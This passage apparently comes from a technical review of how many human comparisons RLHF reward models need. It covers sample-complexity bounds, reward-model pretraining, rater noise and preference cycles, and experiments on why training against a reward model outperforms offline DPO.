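More updates make the share smaller, but people still have to make 75,000 comparisons. This is a lot for an environment with 22 states and five actions, about 680 comparisons for every combination of state and action. The theory explains why a policy can use far more experience than labels, but not why the number of labels should be small. Equal rates also don't guarantee equal numbers, because the constant in the bound on the reward model's error can be very large.

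### What more comparisons bought

In the Reddit project, demonstrations outnumbered comparisons by almost two to one, but the researchers didn't have to pay anyone to write them because Reddit users had already written short summaries of their own posts. About 117,000 were left for training after the researchers filtered the dataset and set some aside for testing. The comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time. Even 2,000 hours would be nearly two minutes per comparison, more than twenty times as long as people spent on each pair of robot or Atari clips.

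Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, of 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8 points. Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons therefore added only about 3.3 points. It would have taken about three times as many comparisons to match the gain from doubling the model's size. If the trend continued beyond 64,000, another 5.5 points would take about 2 million comparisons.

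The rise in accuracy probably wouldn't continue for long, because people disagree about which summary is better. When trained on all the comparisons, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was already approaching the accuracy of a single person. Although it had trained only on Reddit posts, it agreed with labelers on summaries of news articles 66.5% of the time, while labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. A slow rise in accuracy could mean that judging summaries is hard to learn, but it could also mean that the reward model had already learned most of what it could from such noisy labels.

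People also preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained using the comparisons to the Reddit users' summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated the Reddit summaries, the figure was 43%. This seems to favour learning from comparisons, but the demonstrations weren't very good. Labelers gave only 23% of the Reddit summaries the top score for overall quality. The researchers couldn't afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations, so their results don't show how well a policy trained on those would have done.

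### How rankings inflate the count

The size of InstructGPT's human data depends heavily on whether one counts prompts or pairs. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs, so 10,000 ranked prompts could be reported as anything from 60,000 to 360,000 comparisons. At least half of these pairs follow from the others. If a contractor ranks A above B and B above C, then A is also above C. Three comparisons between neighbours are enough to order four responses, and eight are enough to order nine.

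*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) argues that rankings provide more training data than ratings, because ranking nine responses gives 36 pairs while rating them gives nine examples. But ratings also put the responses in order, apart from any ties, so one could extract the same pairs from them. The paper's better argument for rankings is that people are probably more consistent when they compare responses than when they give each one a precise score.

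### Pretraining the judge

By 2025, researchers were also training reward models on large amounts of unlabelled data before using any preference labels. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) first trained a language model to write two responses to each prompt, with no label showing which was better. They then used preference labels to teach it to pick the better response in a pair by answering "A" or "B".

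Without any added labels, their 8-billion-parameter version scored 11.0 points higher on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, than an ordinary reward model trained on the same preference dataset. It also scored 5.1 points higher than a model that answered "A" or "B" but had skipped the first stage. Some of the improvement may come from label smoothing, a change to the loss that discourages overconfidence.

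POLAR takes pretraining much further. Dou and colleagues assembled 184 language models, 78 of which were snapshots of a single model at different stages of its training. For each piece of text, one model wrote two continuations and another wrote one. POLAR learned to score a pair of continuations higher if the same model had written both. Nobody had to label the continuations, because the researchers knew which model had written each one. The version with 7 billion parameters trained on 3.6 trillion tokens this way, nearly as many as the 4 trillion used to pretrain its base model.

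After pretraining, POLAR learned from human rankings of three responses to each prompt. It was trained to score the second-best response above the worst, with the best as a reference. Ranking three responses would normally give three pairs to compare, but each of the 150,000 rankings contributes only one comparison to POLAR's loss. This stage took 16 GPUs about half an hour. Pretraining took 912 GPUs about 175 hours, or roughly 20,000 times as many GPU-hours.

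When training a policy, the researchers supplied a reference answer to each prompt, and POLAR scored the policy's response against it. They used POLAR and several ordinary reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then averaged its scores on 20 benchmarks:

| Reward model | Labelled examples | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | None | 47.4 |
| InternLM2-Reward-20B | Over 2.4 million, from people and AI | 47.7 |
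| Skywork-Reward-27B | 80,000 pairs | 49.4 |
| WorldPM-72B-UltraFeedback | 15 million pairs from public forums, then 100,000 more | 49.6 |
| POLAR-7B | 150,000 rankings of three responses | 56.3 |

The number of labels does not predict these results well. InternLM2-Reward had at least thirty times as many labels as Skywork-Reward, but the policy it trained did slightly worse. WorldPM, from the Qwen group at Alibaba, had nearly 200 times as many as Skywork-Reward, and its policy did about as well as Skywork-Reward's. The reward models also differ in size, base model and quality of labels, so we can't tell how much each of these mattered.

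Dou and colleagues say POLAR needs far fewer labels than competing reward models, but they give two figures for the 8B version of Skywork-Reward: 80,000 pairs in one place and about 40 million examples in another. If the smaller figure is right, POLAR needed more human judgements than Skywork-Reward.

In a fairer test, the researchers kept the human rankings the same and varied everything else. They used another policy, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, which started with an average score of 56.5. An ordinary reward model fitted to POLAR's rankings raised the score to 59.7. Adding reference answers raised it to 60.8, and adding the pretraining stage raised it to 63.2. Pretraining therefore accounted for 2.4 of the 6.7 points gained. With the 1.8-billion-parameter version of POLAR, it accounted for about half of the gain.

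Pretraining helped less with safety. On pairs that test harmlessness, the smaller version of POLAR chose the better response 74.2% of the time, slightly less often than Skywork-Reward-27B, at 75.9%. Before training on any human rankings, the smaller POLAR scored 65.7%. Pretraining a reward model to tell one model's writing from another's is useful, but it still needs human feedback to learn which responses are harmful.

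The two versions of POLAR predicted human preferences about equally well, but the larger one produced better policies. Reward models that skipped pretraining also predicted preferences well but produced much worse policies. Accuracy on held-out comparisons, which Stiennon and colleagues used to measure the value of extra labels, can therefore miss differences that affect the policy.

### Why reward models get so many labels

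No set of human labels comes close to covering every possible response. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ responses of just ten tokens, although nearly all of them are gibberish. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that many different reward functions can fit the same labels perfectly and still give wrong scores on other responses. More labels rule out some of these functions, but training still has to find one that works on new responses.

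Chaudhari and colleagues also describe a premise much like Dong and colleagues' conjecture that a reward model improves faster than a policy as the number of labels grows. They trace it to the notion that supervised learning is simpler than generative modelling, but offer no measurements to support it. The published budgets can't confirm the premise either, but the large number of comparisons in some projects doesn't show that judging outputs is harder to learn than producing them.

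Comparisons usually take less work than demonstrations, so price probably explains much of the pattern. A company that spends the same amount on each will end up with more comparisons, even if the demonstrations teach the policy just as much. A budget also shows only how many labels the developers collected, which may be well below or well above the number at which more labels stopped helping.

The policy also learns to write during pretraining, so a modest number of demonstrations may be enough to teach it what kind of response people want. These demonstrations can help the reward model too. The reward models in the Reddit project and InstructGPT both started from models that had already been trained on demonstrations.

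Reinforcement learning then trains the policy without new labels. Dou and colleagues used no human annotators to prepare their 1.25 million prompts and reference answers. But the answers came from GPT-4o and other leading models, so the policies still benefited from whatever human feedback was used to train those models.

Dou and colleagues also used these prompts and answers to compare training against the reward model POLAR with imitating the answers. Imitation left InternLM3-8B-Instruct's average score almost unchanged at 56.4, while training against POLAR raised it to 63.2. For the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, imitation raised the average from 64.5 to 65.8, and POLAR raised it to 70.5. But POLAR had learned from 150,000 human rankings and 3.6 trillion tokens that the imitating policies were never trained on. Only the policies trained against POLAR learned from their own responses, so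 their advantage could have come from the extra data, this difference in training, or both.

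## How many comparisons a reward model needs

Any calculation of how many comparisons a reward model needs has to assume a form for the reward. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

### The linear case

A linear reward model gives a response the reward $r(x,y) = \theta \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ numbers that describe the response and $\theta$ is the list of their weights. In a language model, these numbers would be the pretrained network's output just before its last layer, so the comparisons only have to determine $d$ weights.

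The maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ is the set of weights that makes people's actual choices most probable. Finding it is the same as minimizing the reward-model loss. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \le \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true set of weights, $n$ is the number of comparisons and $C$ is a constant. The error shrinks as the square root of $d/n$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features roughly doubles the number of comparisons needed.

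The square of the norm on the left is the average squared error in the estimated reward gap over the pairs that people compared. The bound therefore guarantees accurate gaps for those pairs and for others that differ in the same ways. If the two responses in every compared pair had the same value of some feature, changing the weight on that feature would not change the left-hand side.

The number $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the range of possible reward gaps. It matters because people choose the better response about 99% of the time whether the gap is 5 or 6, so their choices barely distinguish the two. Raising the largest possible gap from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons the bound requires by about 870.

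In this setting, a policy trained with DPO needs as many comparisons as a reward model. A policy of the optimal form for such a reward has an implicit reward with the same gaps between responses, so fitting it with DPO is the same logistic regression with the same $d$ unknowns.

The bound depends on the total number of features, although fewer comparisons may be enough if only a few of them affect the reward. It also treats the features as fixed, but developers often train them too. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues' bound has an extra term that doesn't shrink with more comparisons, and they leave open whether it can be removed.

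*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) studies rewards that need not be linear, in a simpler setting where each response is either good or bad. Whether the reward can be learned there depends on the VC dimension of the comparisons, which is the largest number of pairs for which the candidate rewards can produce every possible pattern of winners. A very large class of rewards can still have a small VC dimension if its rewards mostly produce the same winners.

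### An accurate estimate and a bad policy

Zhu and colleagues also construct an example in which an estimate that is accurate in this norm produces a bad policy. The example has four responses, which we can treat as answers to the spyware request. Giving instructions has a true weight of −1, and explaining things clearly has a weight of 0.1.

| Response | True reward | Estimated reward after one unlucky vote |
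|---|---|---|
| Explained refusal | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Four-word refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Clear instructions | −0.9 | 1.5 |
| Unclear instructions | −1 | 1.4 |

Suppose people compare the two sets of instructions 9,999 times, and compare the unclear instructions with the four-word refusal once. The 9,999 votes give a good estimate of the weight on clarity, but the weight on giving instructions depends on a single vote. The refusal's true reward is higher by 1, so the voter has about a 27% chance of picking the instructions. If they do, the fitted weight on giving instructions is the largest allowed, about 1.4.

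The average squared error over the 10,000 compared pairs is still only about 0.001, but a policy that chooses the highest-scoring response will give spyware instructions. The chance of this outcome would stay at 27% even after another million comparisons between the two sets of instructions. Zhu and colleagues see the same kind of failure in overoptimization.

Their remedy is pessimism, which means scoring each policy by the lowest average reward it would get under any weights that fit the data nearly as well as the best ones. For a single response, this amounts to subtracting a penalty from the estimated reward that is larger when the comparisons cover the response's features poorly. In the example, if we measure rewards relative to the four-word refusal, the penalty on either set of instructions is about 100 times the penalty on the explained refusal. More comparisons of the two sets of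 instructions shrink the penalty on the explained refusal towards zero, but the penalty on the instructions stays large.

With this penalty, the policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as long as the comparisons cover the features of the best policy's responses. They don't have to cover everything a bad policy might write, which is encouraging for safety. But the exact calculation may be impractical for a neural reward model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in RLHF has a similar effect, because it keeps the policy near familiar responses.

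### The cost of close calls

Even for a single pair, the number of votes needed depends heavily on how close the two responses are. If people prefer one response with probability $p$, the number of votes needed to distinguish this from a coin toss at 95% confidence is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

This gives about 380 votes for a 55% preference and about 12 for a 75% preference. With that many votes, a typical result only just reaches significance, so about half of such polls would miss the preference. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 780 and 29 votes, respectively.

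Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 55% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.20 and a 75% preference to a gap of 1.10. The larger gap is about 5.5 times the smaller one, and identifying the better response takes only about one thirtieth as many votes. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that for small gaps, the number of votes needed must grow with the inverse square of the gap. With a gap of 0.20, any method that picks the wrong response at most 5% of the time needs at least 81 votes.

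A reward model doesn't have to learn which response is better in each pair separately, because pairs can share the features that make one response better. If the same feature explains the difference in quality in 400 pairs, one vote on each pair can teach the model about as much as 400 votes on one pair. When two good refusals are close in quality, the model may not need to determine which is better, since choosing the wrong one does little harm.

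### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, combine the effects of close calls and poor coverage in one bound. They measure accuracy as the share of test pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. For any threshold $k$, with high probability,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; P(\text{margin} \ge k) \;-\; \frac{D \cdot \text{Comp}}{k^2 \lambda}$$

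The margin is the true reward gap within a test pair, $\lambda$ is the connectivity and $D$ is a constant. $\text{Comp}$ is larger for richer classes of reward functions and shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.

Margins matter because an error of 0.5 in the estimated gap between two responses can reverse their order if the true gap is 0.2, but not if it is 2. Responses with a large gap are therefore easy to rank correctly, even though the gap itself is hard to measure precisely, as the discussion of $\gamma$ showed.

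If the members of two chess clubs never play each other, thousands of games within each club will rank its members but won't show which club is stronger. Similarly, two candidate reward functions might agree on almost every compared pair but disagree about the test responses. Connectivity is the smallest ratio, for any two candidates, of their disagreement on the compared pairs to their disagreement on the test responses. In the spyware example, this ratio falls towards zero as people keep comparing the two sets of instructions.

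Pukdee and colleagues tested these ideas on four public datasets. They trained one linear reward model per dataset, each on 10,000 comparisons, using the frozen features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested all four models on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset, with another reward model supplying the correct answers.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
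|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Reward models trained on the same number of comparisons differed in accuracy by up to eight points. SHP had the smallest margins but beat the first two datasets, which focus more on safety and connect poorly to the general test. UltraFeedback did best, with large margins and the advantage of resembling the test. Margin and connectivity don't fully explain the differences, since PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but scored slightly higher. The experiment doesn't show how well general comparisons would teach a reward model to recognize harm.

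### Choosing what to compare

Developers can improve connectivity by choosing pairs deliberately. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking people about pairs whose feature differences are covered worst by the existing data. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* describes a method that chooses informative comparisons using a reward model's estimates of its own uncertainty. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. The choice of pairs may explain only part of this gain, because the method also changed the training signal and updated the policy as labels arrived. The researchers expect, by extrapolation, a thousandfold gain at a million labels.

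Best-of-N sampling is another way to choose pairs. Developers sample $N$ responses, find the best, and pair it with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* shows that a larger $N$ widens the margins but reduces connectivity.

The math is simplest if the rejected response is a separate random draw. Suppose one response is better than 90% of what the policy writes and another is better than 60%. When the two are paired in the dataset, the odds that the better one is the chosen response are $(0.9/0.6)^{N-1}$ to 1, which is 60% of the time when $N$ is 2 and 99.8% when $N$ is 16. But as $N$ grows, nearly every comparison involves one of the very best responses, so the dataset contains little information about how mediocre responses compare with bad ones.

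On UltraFeedback prompts, a reward model trained on 2,048 comparisons with $N = 16$ was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 comparisons with $N = 2$. The smaller dataset required twice as many generated responses. On artificial data, the advantage of a large $N$ reversed once comparisons were plentiful. With 131,072 comparisons, reward models trained with $N = 2$ were up to 10 points more accurate than those trained with $N = 8$.

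The saving in labels depends on how people find the best response. A knockout tournament among 16 responses takes 15 comparisons. The researchers say it needs at most $\log_2 N$, which would be four, but that is the number of rounds. With 15 comparisons per prompt, the smaller dataset would need about 30,700 human comparisons, nearly four times as many as the larger one. Best-of-16 saves human effort only if people can pick the best response much faster than a knockout allows, as they might with images. In the UltraFeedback test, the researchers used a reward model to pick the best response.

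The mix of sampled responses also matters, because a pair's margin grows faster with $N$ when more of the sampled responses fall between the two in quality. To separate harmful answers from acceptable ones, the researchers therefore recommend including many responses that are flawed but not obviously dangerous. On PKU-SafeRLHF, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially.

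### Ratings or differences

When developers have a numerical rating for each response, they can fit the reward model to the ratings themselves (a pointwise loss) or to the differences between ratings for the same prompt (a pairwise loss). In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) work out when each is better.

Suppose raters give low marks to every answer about medicine, including the good ones. A pointwise loss trains the reward model to fit these low marks, and if it can't fit them well, its other estimates get worse. Training on the difference between the ratings of two responses to the same prompt removes the problem, because the low marks affect both responses equally. But this discards information. If most prompts have only refusals or only harmful answers as responses, few pairs compare a refusal with a harmful answer, although their ratings can still be compared across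 prompts.

Lee and colleagues find that for linear rewards neither loss is always better. In a simulation, the pointwise loss did better when informative pairs were rare and there was no shift between prompts, but the pairwise loss became the better one as the shift grew. They also trained linear models to choose among language-model responses, using 800 training prompts and ratings from three existing reward models. With 64 or more rated responses per prompt, the pairwise loss gave better choices for all three sets of ratings. At 512 responses per prompt, it reduced the shortfall from the best choice by 10% to 24%.

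These losses use numerical differences, which contain more information than a person's choice between two responses. The results therefore don't show that collecting comparisons is better than collecting ratings.

### Errors that more data cannot remove

A 55% preference can mean that two responses are nearly equal, as assumed so far, or that one is much better and most raters didn't notice. Xing models inattention by multiplying the true reward gap by how much attention raters give it. If they register only a fifth of the gap, a 75% preference appears as about 55.5%, and detecting it takes about 320 votes instead of 12.

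Uneven attention causes a worse problem, because it can reverse the ranking. Suppose a patient asks about a drug dose and gets three answers, where A is correct, B is slightly wrong and C is dangerous. B and C have the same layout, so the difference in dose stands out, and 88% of raters prefer B to C. A is harder to compare because its layout is different, and only 60% prefer it to each of the others. The majority is right about every pair, but when people compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks the slightly wrong answer first. More votes in the same proportions would not change these scores.

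A more flexible reward model doesn't solve this, because choices alone can't separate the true reward from the effects of attention and habits such as favouring a familiar format. Other measurements, such as response times, might help. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The most sensitive participant responded about six times as strongly to the same difference as the least sensitive. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times gave some information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not. Judging bars is much simpler than judging long answers, though, and slow responses can have other causes.

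Raters can also disagree because they care about different things. Suppose one rater values safety most and ranks three responses A, B, C. Another cares most about detail and ranks them B, C, A, while a third prefers brevity and ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If the raters compare the three pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either response winning in each pair.

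Pukdee and colleagues used artificial data to measure the effect of this kind of misfit. When the Bradley-Terry model was correct, raising the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 cut the average error in predicted preferences from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. When they altered the preferences so that no set of scores could fit them, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, even though the learned scores kept approaching the best possible ones. They warn that the Bradley-Terry model may also fit badly when someone creates the preferred response by editing the rejected one.

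Real votes contain cycles too. Xing examined 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the odds, compared with an average of 2.5% from chance alone. Xing rejected the hypothesis that any single score per model could explain the votes, but the misfit was small, about 0.003 bits per vote, and the evidence weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The votes combine many people and prompts, so the cycles may come from differences in what voters wanted, uneven attention, or both.

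## The summarization experiment

Training a policy against a reward model usually works better than fitting the policy directly to the comparisons used to train the reward model. This is puzzling because the reward model normally has the same starting point as the policy and learns from the same comparisons, so it can't add any information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues tried to explain the result in a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

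They consider six explanations and favour the one in which a reward model is simpler to learn than a policy. Their experiments therefore bear directly on whether learning to judge summaries takes less data than learning to write them.

### Why both routes should give the same policy

Every policy contains a scoring rule, since one can score a response by the log-probability that the policy gives it. A language model writes one token at a time, so this score is a sum over tokens:

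$$r_\pi(x,y) = \sum_{h} \log \pi(y_h \mid x, y_{<h}) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here $y_h$ is the token in position $h$ and $y_{<h}$ is everything before it. Swamy and colleagues call this a local reward model. An ordinary reward model, which reads the whole response and returns one score, is a global one.

Their first theorem assumes that the global reward models can express exactly the same scoring rules as the policies, that training always finds the best fit, and that there is no reference policy. RLHF and direct fitting then end with the same policy. The proof has three steps:

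1. Both routes begin by minimizing the same logistic loss over the same set of scoring rules, so they find the same rule. In direct fitting, this rule is the log-probability of the fitted policy $\hat\pi$.
2. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy with the highest average reward plus entropy, a bonus for spreading probability over many responses. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$.
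3. The reward is $\log \hat\pi(y \mid x)$, so this probability is simply $\hat\pi(y \mid x)$, and reinforcement learning returns the policy that direct fitting had already found.

Suppose direct fitting assigns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to three possible summaries of a post. Their rewards are then −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. Raising $e$ to these powers gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 again, so using a reward model produces the same probabilities as direct fitting.

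A second theorem adds a reference policy and shows that RLHF gives the same result as DPO if the available policies include the best possible one for each loss. Neither theorem depends on how many comparisons there are or how well they cover the possible responses.

The 2025 version of the paper proves a similar result for SPIN, a method that learns from demonstrations by treating each one as the preferred response and a fresh sample from the policy as the rejected one. For a simplified form of SPIN, the average update is identical to that of ordinary SFT. The rejected samples have no effect on average, because they push down every response in proportion to how often the policy writes it, and the probabilities must still sum to one.

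### The setup

To test the theory in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarize Reddit posts. They used the demonstrations from OpenAI's 2020 summarization project for SFT and 92,900 of its public comparisons for everything after it. Both routes and the global reward model started from the same SFT model, and the global reward model made one pass through the comparisons.

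The offline route trained the policy on the human comparisons with DPO. In the online route, the starting policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, and the reward model ranked them. The highest- and lowest-ranked summaries formed a new pair, and the policy trained on these pairs with DPO instead of the human comparisons. People provided no further labels. Both routes used the same loss function, training settings and number of training steps, so none of these can explain a difference in the results.

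This is a limited form of online training, because the researchers collected all the summaries at the start and didn't sample again as the policy changed.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then compared each policy's summaries of 600 test posts with summaries written by people. The win rate is the share of posts for which it preferred the policy's summary. These are averages over three training runs:

| Training | Win rate, 1.4B parameters | Win rate, 2.8B parameters |
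|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | Not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

When both started from the same SFT model, online DPO beat offline DPO by 6.4 points with the smaller model and 5.9 with the larger one. The smaller model gained 9.6 points when online training followed offline training, compared with 2.5 points from a second pass over the human comparisons. The reward model could therefore improve a policy that had already trained on the same comparisons.

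With 600 posts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points. A 6-point gap that appears at both sizes is unlikely to be luck, but the 1.4-point difference between the two online policies at 2.8B could be.

The online policies might only have learned to write summaries that GPT-4o rates highly. To check, the researchers used a measure that didn't involve GPT-4o. It scored how well each policy explained the comparisons, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In the 2025 version, online training after offline training still improved this score. But if the researchers computed it on the training comparisons, offline DPO had failed to find the best policy for nearly the same objective it was trained on, which would suggest a problem with optimization rather than a shortage of data.

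### Training on fewer comparisons

In the 2025 version, the researchers also trained models with online and offline DPO on smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons. Online DPO stayed about 10 to 12 points ahead throughout. The version submitted to ICLR leaves this experiment out and reports a gap of only about 6 points on the full dataset, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

If a policy just needs more data than a reward model, the gap should eventually close as comparisons accumulate. Swamy and colleagues agree that it should vanish with unlimited data. They think it stayed constant because learning a good summarization policy directly would take far more comparisons than the dataset contains. They also think the reward model may grow more complicated as the data increase while remaining simpler than its best policy. But a narrowing gap would also have fit their explanation,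 so the result does little to test it.

We also can't infer from a gap in win rate how many labels the reward model saves, because that depends on how many more comparisons offline DPO would need to close the gap. If each doubling of the data raised offline DPO's win rate by 3 points, it would need four times as many comparisons to close a 6-point gap. If each doubling added only 1 point, it would need 64 times as many.

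### Five other explanations

Many researchers think online training works because a policy learns more from feedback on its own responses. Yunhao Tang and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2024, and *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, gives a similar account, in which training on the policy's current responses exposes ranking mistakes that fixed comparisons can hide. Swamy and colleagues object that this feedback comes from the reward model, which learned only from the old comparisons. Given the reward model, one could in principle work out the best policy without sampling from the current one.

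This objection applies to a learner with unlimited computing power. The rules of chess contain all the information needed to play perfectly, but people still get better by playing. Fresh responses could help a policy in the same way, by making information it already has easier to use.

Offline training may also let the policy drift too far from its starting point. The KL penalty on this drift is an average over the policy's own responses. Yuda Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that a fixed dataset can therefore control it only if the data cover everything the policy might write. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap. But they cite experiments in which adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO closed only part of the gap, and others in which online training performed better even though staying close to the starting policy mattered little.

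They also point out that both their routes use the same penalty. This is weaker evidence, because the penalty in DPO acts only through the responses in the training pairs. The starting policy wrote those responses in the online route, while most responses in the human comparisons came from other policies.

Swamy and colleagues doubt that the online route is just easier to optimize, since both routes minimize the same loss with the same number of pairs. They also consider a subtler version of this explanation, in which redundant examples reduce the computation needed. Similarly, filling in more squares of a Sudoku makes it easier to solve, even if the original clues already determine the answer. To test this, they added the prompts from the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the number of pairs for online training. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model, and from 60.8%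 to 61.2% for the larger one.

But the first batch of pairs may already have provided most of the benefit. Offline DPO also had room to improve, since a second pass over the data helped and the researchers never tried a third. The pairs also differ in quality, because a single reward model labels all the online pairs by a consistent standard, while the human labels contain the disagreements and mistakes of many people.

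Another possible explanation is that reward models can learn from a wider range of responses than policies can. The human comparisons came from many policies, which might suit the reward model better. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o picked the better one. They expected the gap to shrink if this explanation was right.

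| Training (1.4B parameters) | Human comparisons | SFT model's summaries, GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 56.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 65.2% |

They emphasize the last row, where online training still adds 8.4 points to the offline policy. But the resulting policy has had twice as many training steps, and this time they don't report a second offline pass for comparison. When online and offline training both start from the SFT model and take the same number of steps, the gap falls from 6.4 points to 2.0.

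Swamy and colleagues find the smaller gap unsurprising, because both routes now train on the SFT model's own summaries. We would also expect the gap to shrink if the main advantage of online training were learning from the policy's own responses. The new dataset didn't make summaries harder to judge, so their preferred explanation doesn't account for the decrease. Part of the decrease could be due to chance.

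### Does the reward model learn more?

The remaining explanation is that reward models generalize better than policies to unfamiliar responses. To test it, Swamy and colleagues compared three scoring rules trained on the same human comparisons: a global reward model, a local one without a reference policy, and the implicit reward model of a DPO policy. They measured how well each predicted people's choices on held-out comparisons from the same dataset, where guessing would score 0.5:

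| Scoring rule | Score, 1.4B parameters | Score, 2.8B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO's implicit reward model | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Local reward model | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Global reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

This is the paper's most direct evidence that a reward model learns more than a policy from the same comparisons. But the researchers trained the global model with ten times the learning rate and half the batch size, so it took larger steps and twice as many of them. They chose the local model's lower learning rate because it produced better DPO policies, and the best setting for writing summaries may not be the best one for ranking them. The global model's advantage over the local one was also less than half as large at 2.8B parameters as at 1.4B.

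They then used each scoring rule for best-of-N sampling, with up to 25 summaries per prompt. With enough samples, the global reward model selected the best summaries, followed by the local one and then DPO's implicit one. Even the DPO policy's results improved when its own implicit reward model picked among its summaries, so its samples didn't fully reflect its ability to rank summaries.

Swamy and colleagues therefore don't reject this explanation, but they consider it incomplete because better generalization to unfamiliar responses doesn't explain why the global reward model was already ahead on familiar ones.

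### Policies that suit simple judges

Their own explanation assumes a generation-verification gap, so that the reward is simple enough for a reward model to learn from fairly few comparisons. Reinforcement learning turns this reward into a policy, so the result is always optimal for some simple reward. Direct fitting has to choose from all possible policies, including many that are not optimal for any simple reward.

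In the earlier calculation with noise-free labels, choosing among $2^{20}$ candidates took about an eighth as many examples as choosing among $2^{200}$. Suppose there are $2^{20}$ simple rewards, each with one best policy. Training a reward model first can then lead to only $2^{20}$ policies, even if the policy network could represent $2^{200}$. In learning theory, a proper learner chooses only from the class that contains the right answer, while an improper learner searches a larger class.

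But the reward model and the policy are nearly identical networks, so nothing restricts the reward model to $2^{20}$ candidates. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that, judging by the number of candidates, the two should therefore need the same amount of data. They rely instead on many researchers' observation that neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, even when the networks are large enough to represent complicated ones.

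They reconcile their explanation with the equivalence theorems by pointing out that the theorems assume that learning a reward and learning a policy both find exactly the best fit. When comparisons are limited, many scoring rules fit them about equally well, and training tends to settle on a simple one. A simple reward can require a complicated policy, so a network that learns rewards may settle on a different solution from one that learns policies.

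A third theorem shows that if direct fitting could consider only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, it would find the same policy as RLHF. The theorem assumes the network can represent all of these policies. It doesn't prove that the true reward is simple or establish how many comparisons either method needs, although later work gives such a proof for a special case.

The 2025 version illustrates the idea with a maze. To judge a finished route, a reward model only has to check that it reaches the exit without passing through a wall. It can learn this from comparisons in which successful routes beat all kinds of other routes. A policy has to choose the right direction at every square, and fitting it directly would require comparisons that rank the directions at each one. In a maze of 400 squares, a few dozen successful routes might teach the reward model what counts as success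 but leave many squares unvisited.

Someone with the judge and a map could then work out the right turns without more labels. This takes less data but more computation, which reinforcement learning does for a language model.

Language models need similar foresight because they choose each token before writing the rest. The value of choosing token $y_h$ depends on every way the response could continue:

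$$Q(x, y_{\le h}) = \log \sum_{\text{all continuations}} e^{r(x,y)}$$

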